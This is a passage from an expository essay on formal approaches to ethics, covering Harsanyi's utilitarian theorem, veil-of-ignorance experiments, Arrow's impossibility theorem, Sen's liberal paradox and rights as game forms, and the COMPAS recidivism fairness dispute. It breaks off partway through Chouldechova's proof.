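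3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, "ex ante" meaning before anyone knows how the lottery turns out.

It follows that each person's utilities can be scaled so that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when it gives a higher sum of everyone's expected utilities.

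None of these premises involves addition, so it is not obvious why they should lead to it. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) give a proof that uses little mathematics. Its main step is a comparison like this one: Ann and Bob can each get a prize or nothing, depending on a fair coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Both get their prizes | Neither gets a prize |
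| Lottery 2 | Only Ann gets hers | Only Bob gets his |

Ann has a 50% chance of her prize in either lottery, and so does Bob of his. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. If V is the moral utility of an outcome, then

½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob).

If we set V(neither) to 0, then V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob). When only Ann's prize varies, the moral ranking must match Ann's, so V(only Ann) is her utility multiplied by some positive weight. The same goes for Bob. The theorem does not determine the weights, because that requires comparing one person's utility with another's.

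An egalitarian should object to the proof's use of the Pareto principle for lotteries. Lottery 1 always leaves Ann and Bob equal, while Lottery 2 always produces a winner and a loser, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer Lottery 1 and reject the principle. The usual defence of the principle is that neither Ann nor Bob has any reason to prefer Lottery 1, so choosing it would be for nobody's sake.

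The economist Peter Diamond criticised the independence axiom in 1967. Suppose there is one prize, and it is equally good for Ann or Bob to have it. Independence then implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to Ann, although most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender can answer that winning a prize in a fair draw is a different outcome from getting it through favouritism. That saves the axiom, but it puts a moral judgement back into the description of the outcome.

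### What the numbers measure

Harsanyi's utilities represent rankings of lotteries, but utilitarians want to add up well-being, meaning how well people's lives go. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had not shown that the two are the same quantity.

Suppose the numbers in the table measure well-being in the three societies, and everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being. A's average utility is then (2 + 7 + 10)/3 = 6.33, B's is (5 + 7 + 8)/3 = 6.67 and C's is 6. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone now picks B, although A has the most well-being. If utility is instead −1/w³, where w is well-being, they pick C, which is also the maximin choice. These choosers all face the same odds and maximise expected utility. They differ only in how cautious they are about well-being, so Harsanyi's argument can lead to any of the three societies.

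As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain, the theorem still links the right attitude to risk in one life to the right attitude to inequality between lives, provided that well-being is comparable and it makes no moral difference who has which level of it. If a sure, moderate level of well-being is better for someone than an even chance of doubling it or losing it all, then a benefit also matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Deriving utilitarianism requires the further claim that the gamble is exactly as good for that person as the sure level. The philosopher John Broome, who did much to popularise the theorem, concedes that this claim looks implausible at first.

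Sen called the aggregation theorem "primarily a representation theorem", meaning that it shows how to write a ranking in numbers but not what the numbers measure. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse this criticism without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it. Stating the dispute as a theorem evidently did not stop people from taking the side they were already on. Weymark returned to the question in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005). He granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he did not find the proposal built on it convincing as ethics.

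The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" ever had the precise meaning that the objection needs. She compares it to the size of cubic parcels. Everyone can agree which of two parcels is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, face area or volume, and doubling the width multiplies the volume by eight. She argues that before decision theory, people could say which of two lives was better but had not settled what it meant for one improvement to be twice as large as another. Harsanyi settled it by choosing the scale on which expected utility works. On this view, he was giving a vague word an exact meaning, as physicists did with "mass" after relativity, rather than confusing two quantities.

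Greaves grants that Harsanyi should have said he was doing this. She also accepts the separate objection that his theorems support at most a weighted sum, in which some people could count for more than others.

Her reply successfully defends Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but it makes the conclusion less informative. If utility defines well-being, then the cautious person who picks B and the bolder person who picks A are both maximising well-being. A utilitarian and a prioritarian could rank every society identically and differ only in what they call the numbers. This leaves unresolved the original dispute about how much the worst-off group's loss should count against everyone else's gain.

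There are other ways to give well-being a scale. For example, health economists ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. That method has its own assumption, that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.

### What people choose behind the veil

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, four of them preregistered, on how 6,261 real people responded to such choices. Participants thought about a dilemma from behind the veil and then answered the ordinary version. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had not done the veil exercise. This is close to the test missing from the research on neutral wording, because the same people see the stripped-down problem and then the original.

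One of the problems was the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In the veil version, participants considered what they would want, purely out of self-interest, if they were equally likely to be any of the six people. Pushing would give them a 5 in 6 chance of living, compared with 1 in 6 for not pushing. People who did this exercise first were more likely to approve of pushing in the standard dilemma. The exercise also made people more utilitarian about a medical dilemma, self-driving cars and a real donation. The careers site Ladders reports that in the donation experiment $200 could cure two people of blindness in India or one in the United States.

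During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked participants who should get a hospital's last ventilator in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*. Staff are already preparing a 65-year-old for the ventilator when a 25-year-old arrives. Whoever gets it will live to 80, and the other will die. In the veil version, participants had a 50% chance of being either patient. If the older patient gets the ventilator, a participant would die at either 80 or 25, an average of 52.5. If the younger one gets it, a participant would die at either 65 or 80, an average of 72.5.

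In the first study, with 414 people, 65.8% of those who had done the exercise judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53.2% of the control group. In the replication, which had a target of 1,276 people and analysed 1,256, the difference was smaller (61.2% compared with 53.0%) and varied a great deal by age.

| Age of participant | Control group | After the veil exercise |
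|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 65.8% (292 people) | 61.8% (199 people) |
| 31–59 | 47.4% (399 people) | 60.5% (256 people) |
| 60 and over | 32.9% (73 people) | 62.2% (37 people) |

Most older people in the control group opposed favouring the young, while most of those who had done the exercise accepted it. The two groups were made up of different people, and the second had only 37, so the true share who accept it after the exercise could be from about 46% to 76%. When the researchers included people who had failed a comprehension check, the share was 55.4% of 74 people. The direction is still clear, and the age gap disappeared, as one would expect if self-interest had been distorting people's judgements.

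But the older participants moved to the younger ones' view, and the younger ones hardly moved. Both groups had something to gain in the ordinary version, so correcting for self-interest could have brought them together somewhere in the middle. One possible explanation is that the veil question described participants' gains and losses only in years of life. That leaves out being first in the queue, which matters a great deal to people who believe in first come, first served but doesn't raise anyone's life expectancy.

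Many people also did not think that their choice behind the veil settled what was morally acceptable. During the exercise, 83% of the youngest group wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 62% of them then judged that choice morally acceptable.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, found that the veil led people to favour the worst-off. Their five studies had 2,508 participants, who earned a bonus by harvesting trees in groups of four, with fields ranging from sparse to dense. An AI assistant could either help the players with the sparsest fields or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the densest. Participants behind the veil chose the assistant's rule without knowing which field was theirs, while the control group knew.

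After the harvest, the researchers gave everyone a new position at random and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. The last column below covers people who now stood to gain by switching rules. The odds are the share who did something divided by the share who did not. An odds ratio of 2.6 means the odds were 2.6 times as high in the veil group.

| Study | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-placed | Odds ratio for keeping the same rule later |
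|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version (239 people) | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2. Larger repeat (890) | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3. Live video game (891) | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4. Participants knew the other players were bots (253) | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| 5. Rules labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" (235) | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-placed, 66% of the veil group stuck with that choice against their own interest, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%. So the veil made people more likely to stick with their choice only if they had chosen to help the worst-placed.

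In the fifth study, participants could still see bar charts of how each rule affected each player, but they no longer read that one rule was for "the players who are most disadvantaged". The veil no longer had a significant effect. The sample was small, although the first study found a large effect with about as many people. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a description in words to start reasoning morally. If so, removing the moral vocabulary can also remove the impartial thinking that the veil is supposed to encourage.

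They also argue that people behind the veil thought more about fairness than about risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. The comparison favours fairness because people gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness.

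### Whether this supports utilitarianism

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings further support consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results. This inference works only if the veil makes people more impartial without steering them towards a particular answer.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, think the veil-of-ignorance exercise steers people's choices. In the self-driving car dilemma, the car can swerve and kill its one passenger or carry on and kill nine pedestrians. People doing the exercise are told that they have a 9 in 10 chance of living if the car swerves and a 1 in 10 chance if it does not, and are asked to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". Anyone who wants to live will choose to swerve, which is also the utilitarian option, so the choice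 shows little about their morals.

This is a good objection to counting the answers people give during the exercise, but the main results come from the moral judgements they make afterwards. Huang and her co-authors also tested a version with 735 people in which the control group got reversed odds, with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. The control group also did the arithmetic and imagined themselves in the dilemma, yet they were less utilitarian afterwards than the veil group. So the equal odds matter, and calculation alone does not explain the effect. But the reversed odds made saving the passenger the selfish choice, so part of the difference could arise because people in both groups wanted to stay consistent with the answer they had just given. The 2019 paper reports that anchoring, a pull towards an earlier number or answer, cannot explain the effects across its experiments.

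Martin and colleagues prefer to tell people that they are equally likely to be the passenger or a pedestrian. The chooser then has a 50% chance of living whatever the car does, so self-interest gives no reason to prefer either option. People still became more utilitarian and more willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passenger, which is better evidence that they cared about the number of deaths. The setup also shows how much depends on who sets the odds, since a 50% chance of being the lone passenger gives equal weight to each role rather than to each person.

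The experiments also offered different choices, which is a bigger problem for the inference. Saving the 25-year-old gives both the higher average age at death and the better worst case, because the worst outcome is then dying at 65 rather than at 25. Harsanyi and Rawls would both choose it, so the ventilator studies cannot support one over the other. The tree game did make people choose between a larger total harvest and helping the worst-placed, and most of those behind the veil chose to help the worst-placed. Together, the studies suggest that the veil makes people less partial to themselves, but they give little reason to think that it makes them utilitarians.

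Even a unanimous result would not settle what is right without a further argument that the veil is the correct test of fairness. Huang and colleagues make this point about their ventilator studies.

### What the veil leaves out

The patient who arrived first has a claim that does not depend on how many years anyone will live. Behind the veil, that claim can count only if a first come, first served rule improves people's prospects, for example by sparing them a contest at the hospital door. Robert Nozick raised a more general objection to Rawls, that people who do not know what they have made, bought or inherited cannot choose principles that respect those histories for their own sake. Rawls replied that his principles do not impose a fixed pattern of holdings, and that a fair distribution must result from a fair social process that people actually carry out. This reply allows for entitlements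 only if they arise under fair rules, so it does not address Nozick's claim that some entitlements come before the rules.

Choosing behind the veil also leaves out actual consent. A person behind it might agree to a policy of pushing one man off a bridge to save five, but the man on the bridge has not agreed to anything. If he would have accepted the gamble before knowing his place, that is a reason to think the policy is impartial, but it does not give anyone his permission to push him. Similarly, a stranger is not entitled to take someone's bicycle and leave a fair price for it just because the owner would have accepted the offer.

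Reasoning behind the veil also ignores the difference between harming someone and failing to save them. In another version of the trolley problem, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Behind the veil, the chance of surviving is 5 in 6 if the bystander pulls the switch and 1 in 6 otherwise, the same as on the footbridge. Yet most people approve of pulling the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. When nobody has to be harmed, people generally prefer to save the larger number even without the veil. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, the overwhelming majority chose to send a lifeboat to five people rather than one. The disagreement about the footbridge is over pushing the man, which the odds of survival don't take into account.

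A defender can restore some of this by describing the outcomes more fully. Living in a society where strangers may push people off bridges is frightening, and a chooser could count that fear as a harm. But then pushing is wrong only because people find out about it, which is not what the objectors meant.

The device is easier to justify when the ignorance is real. If a town adopts a speed limit that lowers everyone's chance of dying, each resident can accept it for their own sake, even though nobody knows whom it will save. A ventilator policy that favours the young comes fairly close to this for people who live under it all their lives, since it gives them higher priority at 25 and lower priority at 65. A patient who is already 65 when the hospital adopts the policy gets the lower priority without ever having had the higher one.

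## What proofs about voting and rights make clear

Harsanyi's theorem starts from modest premises and reaches a conclusion that many people dislike. Other proofs show that premises that look just as modest cannot all be satisfied together. These impossibility proofs are probably the best argument for recasting moral questions as mathematics. Someone who accepts every premise learns that they must give one up, and people who disagree can find out which one each of them would reject.

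### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three members of a city council rank three bullets.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | A | B | C |
| Councillor 2 | B | C | A |
| Councillor 3 | C | A | B |

If the three councillors vote on two options at a time, A beats B by two votes to one, because councillors 1 and 3 prefer it. B beats C with the votes of councillors 1 and 2, and C beats A with the votes of councillors 2 and 3. Each councillor has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this paradox in 1785.

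A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the council first votes between A and B and then compares the winner with C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins. Whichever option wins, two of the three members prefer the same alternative to it. Cycles need not be common, though. If every combination of strict rankings were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%.

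### Arrow's theorem

One response is to blame majority voting and look for a better procedure. Kenneth Arrow, who was then a graduate student in economics, asked whether any procedure could do the job. In 1951 he published a proof about aggregation rules that take everyone's rankings and produce one ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

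1. The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people happen to have.
2. The answer is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too. This is a weak form of the Pareto principle.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever anyone else wants.
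5. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Majority voting on pairs of options fails the second condition.

The fifth condition, independence, is the least familiar, and the Borda count, another old voting method, violates it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. A gets 8 points and B gets 7, so A wins. If the two voters submit B, C, A instead, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B. Voters could deliberately rank a rival below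 an option they don't care about, which is one of the better reasons for wanting independence.

The proof works by shrinking the group of people who can get their way. A group is decisive if the overall ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else thinks. By the third condition, all the voters together are decisive. Any decisive group with at least two members can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second part ranks them B, C, A, and anyone else ranks them C, A, B, as in the council's cycle.

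Both parts prefer B to C, so the overall ranking puts B above C. If it puts A level with B or higher, then A is above C, which only the first part wanted. If it puts A below B, only the second part wanted that. Either way, a smaller group has got what it wanted on one pair of options although everyone else opposed it. By independence, it will win on that pair whenever everyone else opposes it, wherever people place the third option.

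The smaller group can then win on other pairs too. Suppose it wins on A over C, its members rank the options A, C, B, and everyone else puts C first and ranks A and B in any order. The group gets A above C, and C is above B because everyone agrees on that, so A is above B. This holds however the others rank A and B, so the group gets A above B whenever all its members prefer A to B. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, which makes the smaller group decisive as well. Splitting it again gives a still smaller decisive group, and this continues until one person is left, who is a dictator.

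In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) argues that people could hardly have anticipated this result through common sense and informal reasoning. That seems right, because each condition is easy to accept alone and the problem appears only when someone combines them carefully. Arrow also openly called his conditions "value judgments", and people can see from his list what they would be agreeing to.

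### What the theorem means for democracy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers follow the political scientist William Riker, who argued in 1982 that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. This is a good objection to the idea that voters always have a collective ranking which any fair procedure would uncover, because the council's cycle has no such ranking. But many defences of democracy don't need one. People can value elections because everyone gets an equal say or because voters can throw out a bad government, and Arrow's conditions don't deal with either of these reasons.

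The theorem also covers only rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real preferences often have a pattern. Suppose three residents are choosing a speed limit of 20, 30 or 40. One wants the lowest limit possible, one wants the highest, and the third wants 30 but would take 40 over 20. Majority voting then ranks 30 first, 40 second and 20 third, with no cycle. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting produces no cycles and the middle voter's favourite wins if the options lie along a line and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite.

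When three options are arranged along a line, three voters can produce a cycle only if one of them ranks the middle option last. In the council's case, each bullet is some councillor's last choice, so this condition is met whichever bullet is in the middle. Cycles are therefore unlikely in a dispute over one quantity, such as a speed or a budget. They are more likely in a moral dispute with several dimensions, and Denver's had at least two. There is some evidence that discussion can help by getting people to see the options along the same line, even if they still disagree about which is best.

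Other people drop one of the remaining conditions. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing the second condition, so that only strict preferences have to be transitive, leaves rules that give each member of some group a veto, which few people would consider an improvement. Independence is easier to reject. The political theorist Gerry Mackie points out that it forbids using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether Americans preferred Al Gore or George W. Bush in 2000, even though Nader was on the ballot and therefore relevant. Arrow's rules also use only rankings, and some economists avoid his result by adding information about how much each person gains or loses.

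The theorem's vocabulary also needs care. A committee of three that decides by majority vote might include a member, Zelig, who has no opinions and always adopts those of whoever sits nearest. Zelig is always on the winning side and so fits Arrow's definition of a dictator, despite having no power at all. The example works only because Zelig's habit limits which rankings can occur, and under Arrow's first condition a dictator would also prevail against everyone else's opposition. Still, a reader told that the only alternative to inconsistency is "dictatorship" needs to know what the word means in the proof. Restating a moral question as mathematics removes loaded words, but Arrow's theorem uses one as the name of a technical condition.

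The theorem is not a reason for despair, because on Sen's view a good theory should end up close to an impossibility. He observes in the lecture that when several procedures satisfy a set of conditions, people have to add more conditions to choose between them, until only one procedure is left. One further condition can then rule out that procedure too.

### Two people and one book

Arrow thought that no one could dispute respecting unanimous preferences, except perhaps someone with "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Sen (1970) gave a reason to dispute it in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He started from a familiar complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If someone wants pink walls at home, society should permit them, even if most of the neighbours would prefer white. Sen asked what happens if a society guarantees a tiny amount of this liberty.

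Sen kept two of Arrow's conditions, that the rule must handle any preferences and that it must respect unanimity. He dropped independence, and instead of a full ranking he required only that there be a best option to choose. He then added a condition called minimal liberalism, which requires that at least two people each have at least one pair of options that their own preference decides between, whichever option they prefer. The intended pairs differ only in something personal, like the colour of a bedroom wall.

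Sen's example involves two people and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that was the subject of an obscenity trial in London in 1960. Most later writers call the two people Prude and Lewd. The example has three possible outcomes.

- Prude would most like nobody to read the book. If somebody must, Prude would rather take on the task than expose Lewd to it. So Prude's ranking is nobody, Prude, Lewd.
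- Lewd thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it. Lewd would enjoy it, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. So Lewd's ranking is Prude, Lewd, nobody.

The cycle takes three comparisons. The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it concerns only what Prude reads, so Prude's preference decides it, and society must rank nobody reading it higher. Likewise, the choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it concerns only what Lewd reads, so society must rank Lewd reading it higher. Both would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so by unanimity society must rank Prude reading it higher. Society therefore ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it.

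| Outcome | Better outcome available | Why society must prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads the book | Nobody reads it | Prude's right over Prude's own reading |
| Nobody reads the book | Lewd reads it | Lewd's right over Lewd's own reading |
| Lewd reads the book | Prude reads it | Both prefer it |

Arrow's proof has to compare the group's answers across several sets of rankings, but Sen's needs only this one. *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) calls such a case an impasse, meaning that no decision satisfies the conditions when people have these preferences.

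Anyone who accepts the three conditions has to give something up. One option is to ignore nosy preferences, such as Prude's and Lewd's opinions of each other's reading. The unanimous preference then disappears, but somebody has to decide which preferences are nosy. Most people would discount a wish that a neighbour read better books, but a wish that the neighbour stop smoking indoors is harder to classify.

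Another option is to weaken unanimity, which Sen criticized. Prude and Lewd agree on the outcome for opposite reasons, since Prude wants to protect Lewd and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm. It is not obvious that society should act on such an agreement. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, suggests that reflecting on the paradox can change how people interpret "preference" and "unanimity" and which principles of social decision they accept.

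The third option is to let people trade their rights, since owning a right usually includes being free to waive it. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But the contract would be difficult to enforce. Prude would be tempted to leave the book unread and Lewd to borrow another copy, so someone would have to inspect what both of them do in private, and a liberal could reasonably object to that.

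The proof gives no reason to prefer any of these options over the others. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later argued that anyone who cares about fairness for its own sake must sometimes favour a legal rule that makes everybody worse off. They took this similar conflict as an argument against fairness, whereas Sen had taken his as an argument against unanimity.

### Whether a right is a ranking

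Sen's main critics accepted that the proof was valid but disputed how he had translated the word "right" into mathematics. In ordinary language, Lewd's right to read means that Lewd may pick up the book or leave it. Sen's condition restricts outcomes instead of describing what Lewd may do. If Lewd prefers reading, society must not choose the outcome in which nobody reads when the one in which Lewd reads is available.

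Nozick made this objection in 1974. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, he writes that rights "do not determine a social ordering" but set the constraints within which society chooses. People fix some features of the world by exercising their rights as they like, and society may then rank any possibilities that remain. On this view, whether Lewd reads the book is not for society to rank, so the cycle does not arise.

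Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) offered a more exact version, with an example in which Sen's condition gives the wrong answer. Ann and Bob each own a white shirt and a blue one, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Ann wants their shirts to match, and Bob wants them to differ.

| | Bob wears white | Bob wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Ann wears white | Ann's 1st choice, Bob's 3rd | Ann's 3rd choice, Bob's 1st |
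| Ann wears blue | Ann's 4th choice, Bob's 2nd | Ann's 2nd choice, Bob's 4th |

Ann and Bob dress at the same time and know nothing about each other's preferences. Suppose both are cautious and follow maximin. At worst, white leaves Ann with her third choice and blue leaves her with her fourth, so she wears white. Bob wears white for the same reason. But he would have preferred to wear blue while Ann wore white, and that outcome differs from the actual one only in his shirt. If Bob's right covers that pair of outcomes in Sen's sense, society has violated it, even though Bob chose his own shirt.

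If both had aimed for their best possible outcome, Ann would still have worn white but Bob would have worn blue. The outcome changes even though the preferences and rights are the same and nobody interferes in either case. So no rule that determines the outcome from people's preferences alone can describe what it is to respect this right. Abramowitz and Mattei separate conditions that depend on the procedure from those an observer can check using only preferences and outcomes. Someone who knew only that Bob preferred blue and ended up in white could not tell whether he had guessed badly or Ann had locked up his blue shirt.

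Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, trace the problem to an assumption about consistency. If Ann could wear only white and Bob knew it, he would choose blue, and Sen's condition would match the ordinary idea of his right. The assumption is that if society rejects an outcome in this narrow case, it must also reject it when more outcomes are possible. This is a sensible demand on a planner who picks outcomes from a list, but there is no reason why the result of Ann and Bob's separate choices should obey it.

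### The book as a game

Gaertner and colleagues represent rights by a game form, which lists the players, the moves each may make and the outcome of every combination of moves, but leaves out what the players want. A person has a right when certain moves are open to them and certain moves against them are forbidden. The society respects everyone's rights as long as nobody makes a forbidden move, whatever the outcome.

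Sen's example has to change a little to fit. Pattanaik and Xu point out that with one copy of the book and at most one reader, somebody has to decide who gets it, which is a problem of allocation rather than of two private choices. If Prude and Lewd each have a copy, there is a fourth outcome, in which both read. Prude would presumably like this least and Lewd would like it most, and their other preferences can stay the same.

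| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | Prude's 4th choice, Lewd's 1st | 2nd choice of both |
| Prude does not read | 3rd choice of both | Prude's 1st choice, Lewd's 4th |

Regardless of what the other does, Prude is better off not reading and Lewd is better off reading, so Lewd reads and Prude doesn't. Rights no longer determine any ranking, so there is no cycle, and nobody has violated a right. Nozick and Gaertner and colleagues have therefore removed the contradiction.

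They have not removed the conflict, because both people would prefer the top right-hand outcome, where only Prude reads, to the one that results. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result that is worse for both. An official who insisted on unanimity would have to forbid Prude to leave the book closed or Lewd to open it, or hold them to a contract. Liberty here produces an outcome that unanimity rules out, whereas in Sen's version the two together rule out every outcome.

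Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, say that the game-form accounts aren't meant to resolve Sen's paradox, and that other economists have proved several versions of it for game forms. The philosopher Philip Pettit has suggested parallels between Sen's idea of freedom and his own republican one. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, argues that the two are so similar formally that a version of the paradox also arises for republican freedom. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science site, the philosopher Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can return even if each person describes and understands the same events differently. The paradox arises under so many translations of "right" or "freedom" that there is good evidence Sen found a real conflict, even if his own translation was faulty.

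The game form has its own gaps, because it leaves out motives by design and some rights depend on them. Pattanaik and Xu give the example of a worker's right to practise a religion. The employer may fire the worker for many reasons, but not for being a Muslim. Firing is the same move in either case, so a list of permitted and forbidden moves can't capture the right without referring to the employer's motive.

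Some rights also don't involve a choice by the person who holds them. Pattanaik and Xu mention the right not to be arrested without a warrant, and a child's right to free schooling, which obliges the state to provide a school whatever the child or the parents do. Defining the right by outcomes looks more promising for schooling than for the shirts, because what matters is that a school is within reach. The things we call rights may be too varied for a single formula to cover them all.

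### Who decides which moves are allowed

Gaertner and colleagues had themselves asked how a society decides which moves a player may make. In a 1992 reply quoted by Suzumura and Yoshihara, Sen thought that the relationship between the two accounts depended on how that question was answered. "We must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'," he wrote, because one has to look at their content and the reasons for it.

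Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the problem with a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. The railway company could adopt either of two rules.

| | Smoker may smoke freely | Smoker needs the other's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker's options | Stay or leave | Give permission or refuse it |
| What happens | The smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves | The non-smoker refuses, nobody smokes and both stay |

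The results follow from ordinary preferences. The smoker wants to smoke, preferably alone, and the non-smoker wants clean air but would rather leave than sit in smoke. Both rules are proper game forms, and everyone keeps to the permitted moves under both. The formalism does not determine which of them is the liberal rule. To choose, the company has to ask what smoke does to the person breathing it, and whether losing a seat is worse than going without a cigarette. Those are judgements about outcomes, the subject of Sen's version.

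This is a strong reply to the view that game forms make outcomes irrelevant to rights, but it does not show that Sen's condition is right in the case of the shirts. Even if a society gave people the right to choose their clothes because of the good results, Bob would have no complaint about a day when he chose badly.

Suzumura and Yoshihara respond by adding an earlier stage in which people choose the rules, and may care about the procedure itself as well as its outcome. They prove that, under certain conditions, a democratic method can select a set of rights that is liberal and efficient. But the people choosing need views about whether a smoker should have to ask permission, which is what the two passengers disagreed about.

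## Fairness in prediction as a problem in statistics

Impossibility proofs like those about voting also exist for predictions about people. They came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that courts in many parts of the United States use when deciding on bail, sentences and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the score from a questionnaire about prior arrests, crime among friends and family, work, housing, drug use and personality, but not race. Scores run from 1 to 10, and a higher score should mean that the defendant is more likely to reoffend.

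### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years and "higher risk" as any score above 4.

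The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score. The predictive value is the share of people with a higher-risk score who reoffended. The percentages below come from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39.4% (966 of 2,454) |
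| False positive rate | 44.8% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| Miss rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Predictive value of a higher-risk score | 63.0% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59.1% (505 of 854) |
| Low scorers who reoffended | 35.0% (532 of 1,522) | 28.8% (461 of 1,600) |

ProPublica pointed to the false positive and miss rates. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe answered that the predictive values were about equal, so a judge could expect roughly six in ten defendants with a higher-risk score to reoffend, whatever their race. An earlier validation study by the company had also found that the score correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants 69% of the time for white defendants and 67% for black ones. ProPublica's figures were lower but also nearly equal,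 at 62.5% and 62.3%.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp sided with Northpointe in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016). They argued that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

The two sides mostly agreed about the numbers but measured fairness differently. ProPublica's measure suggested a bias against Black defendants, while Northpointe's suggested that the score was, if anything, a little lenient towards them, because they reoffended slightly more often than white defendants with the same label. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle "treat like cases alike" doesn't settle the dispute. The principle supports ProPublica's complaint if people count as alike when they behave alike, and Northpointe's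 reply if they count as alike when they have the same score.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had made an important mistake by keeping too many reoffenders in its two-year data. This raised the base rates and predictive values but left the false positive and miss rates about the same. Some critics also thought that a cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tried other cutoffs, including 7, and still found large gaps in the error rates.

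### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that some gap was unavoidable. For the proof, suppose a group has N members, and let p be its base rate, the share of members who reoffend.

1. pN people reoffend. If FNR is the miss rate (short for "false negative rate"), the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
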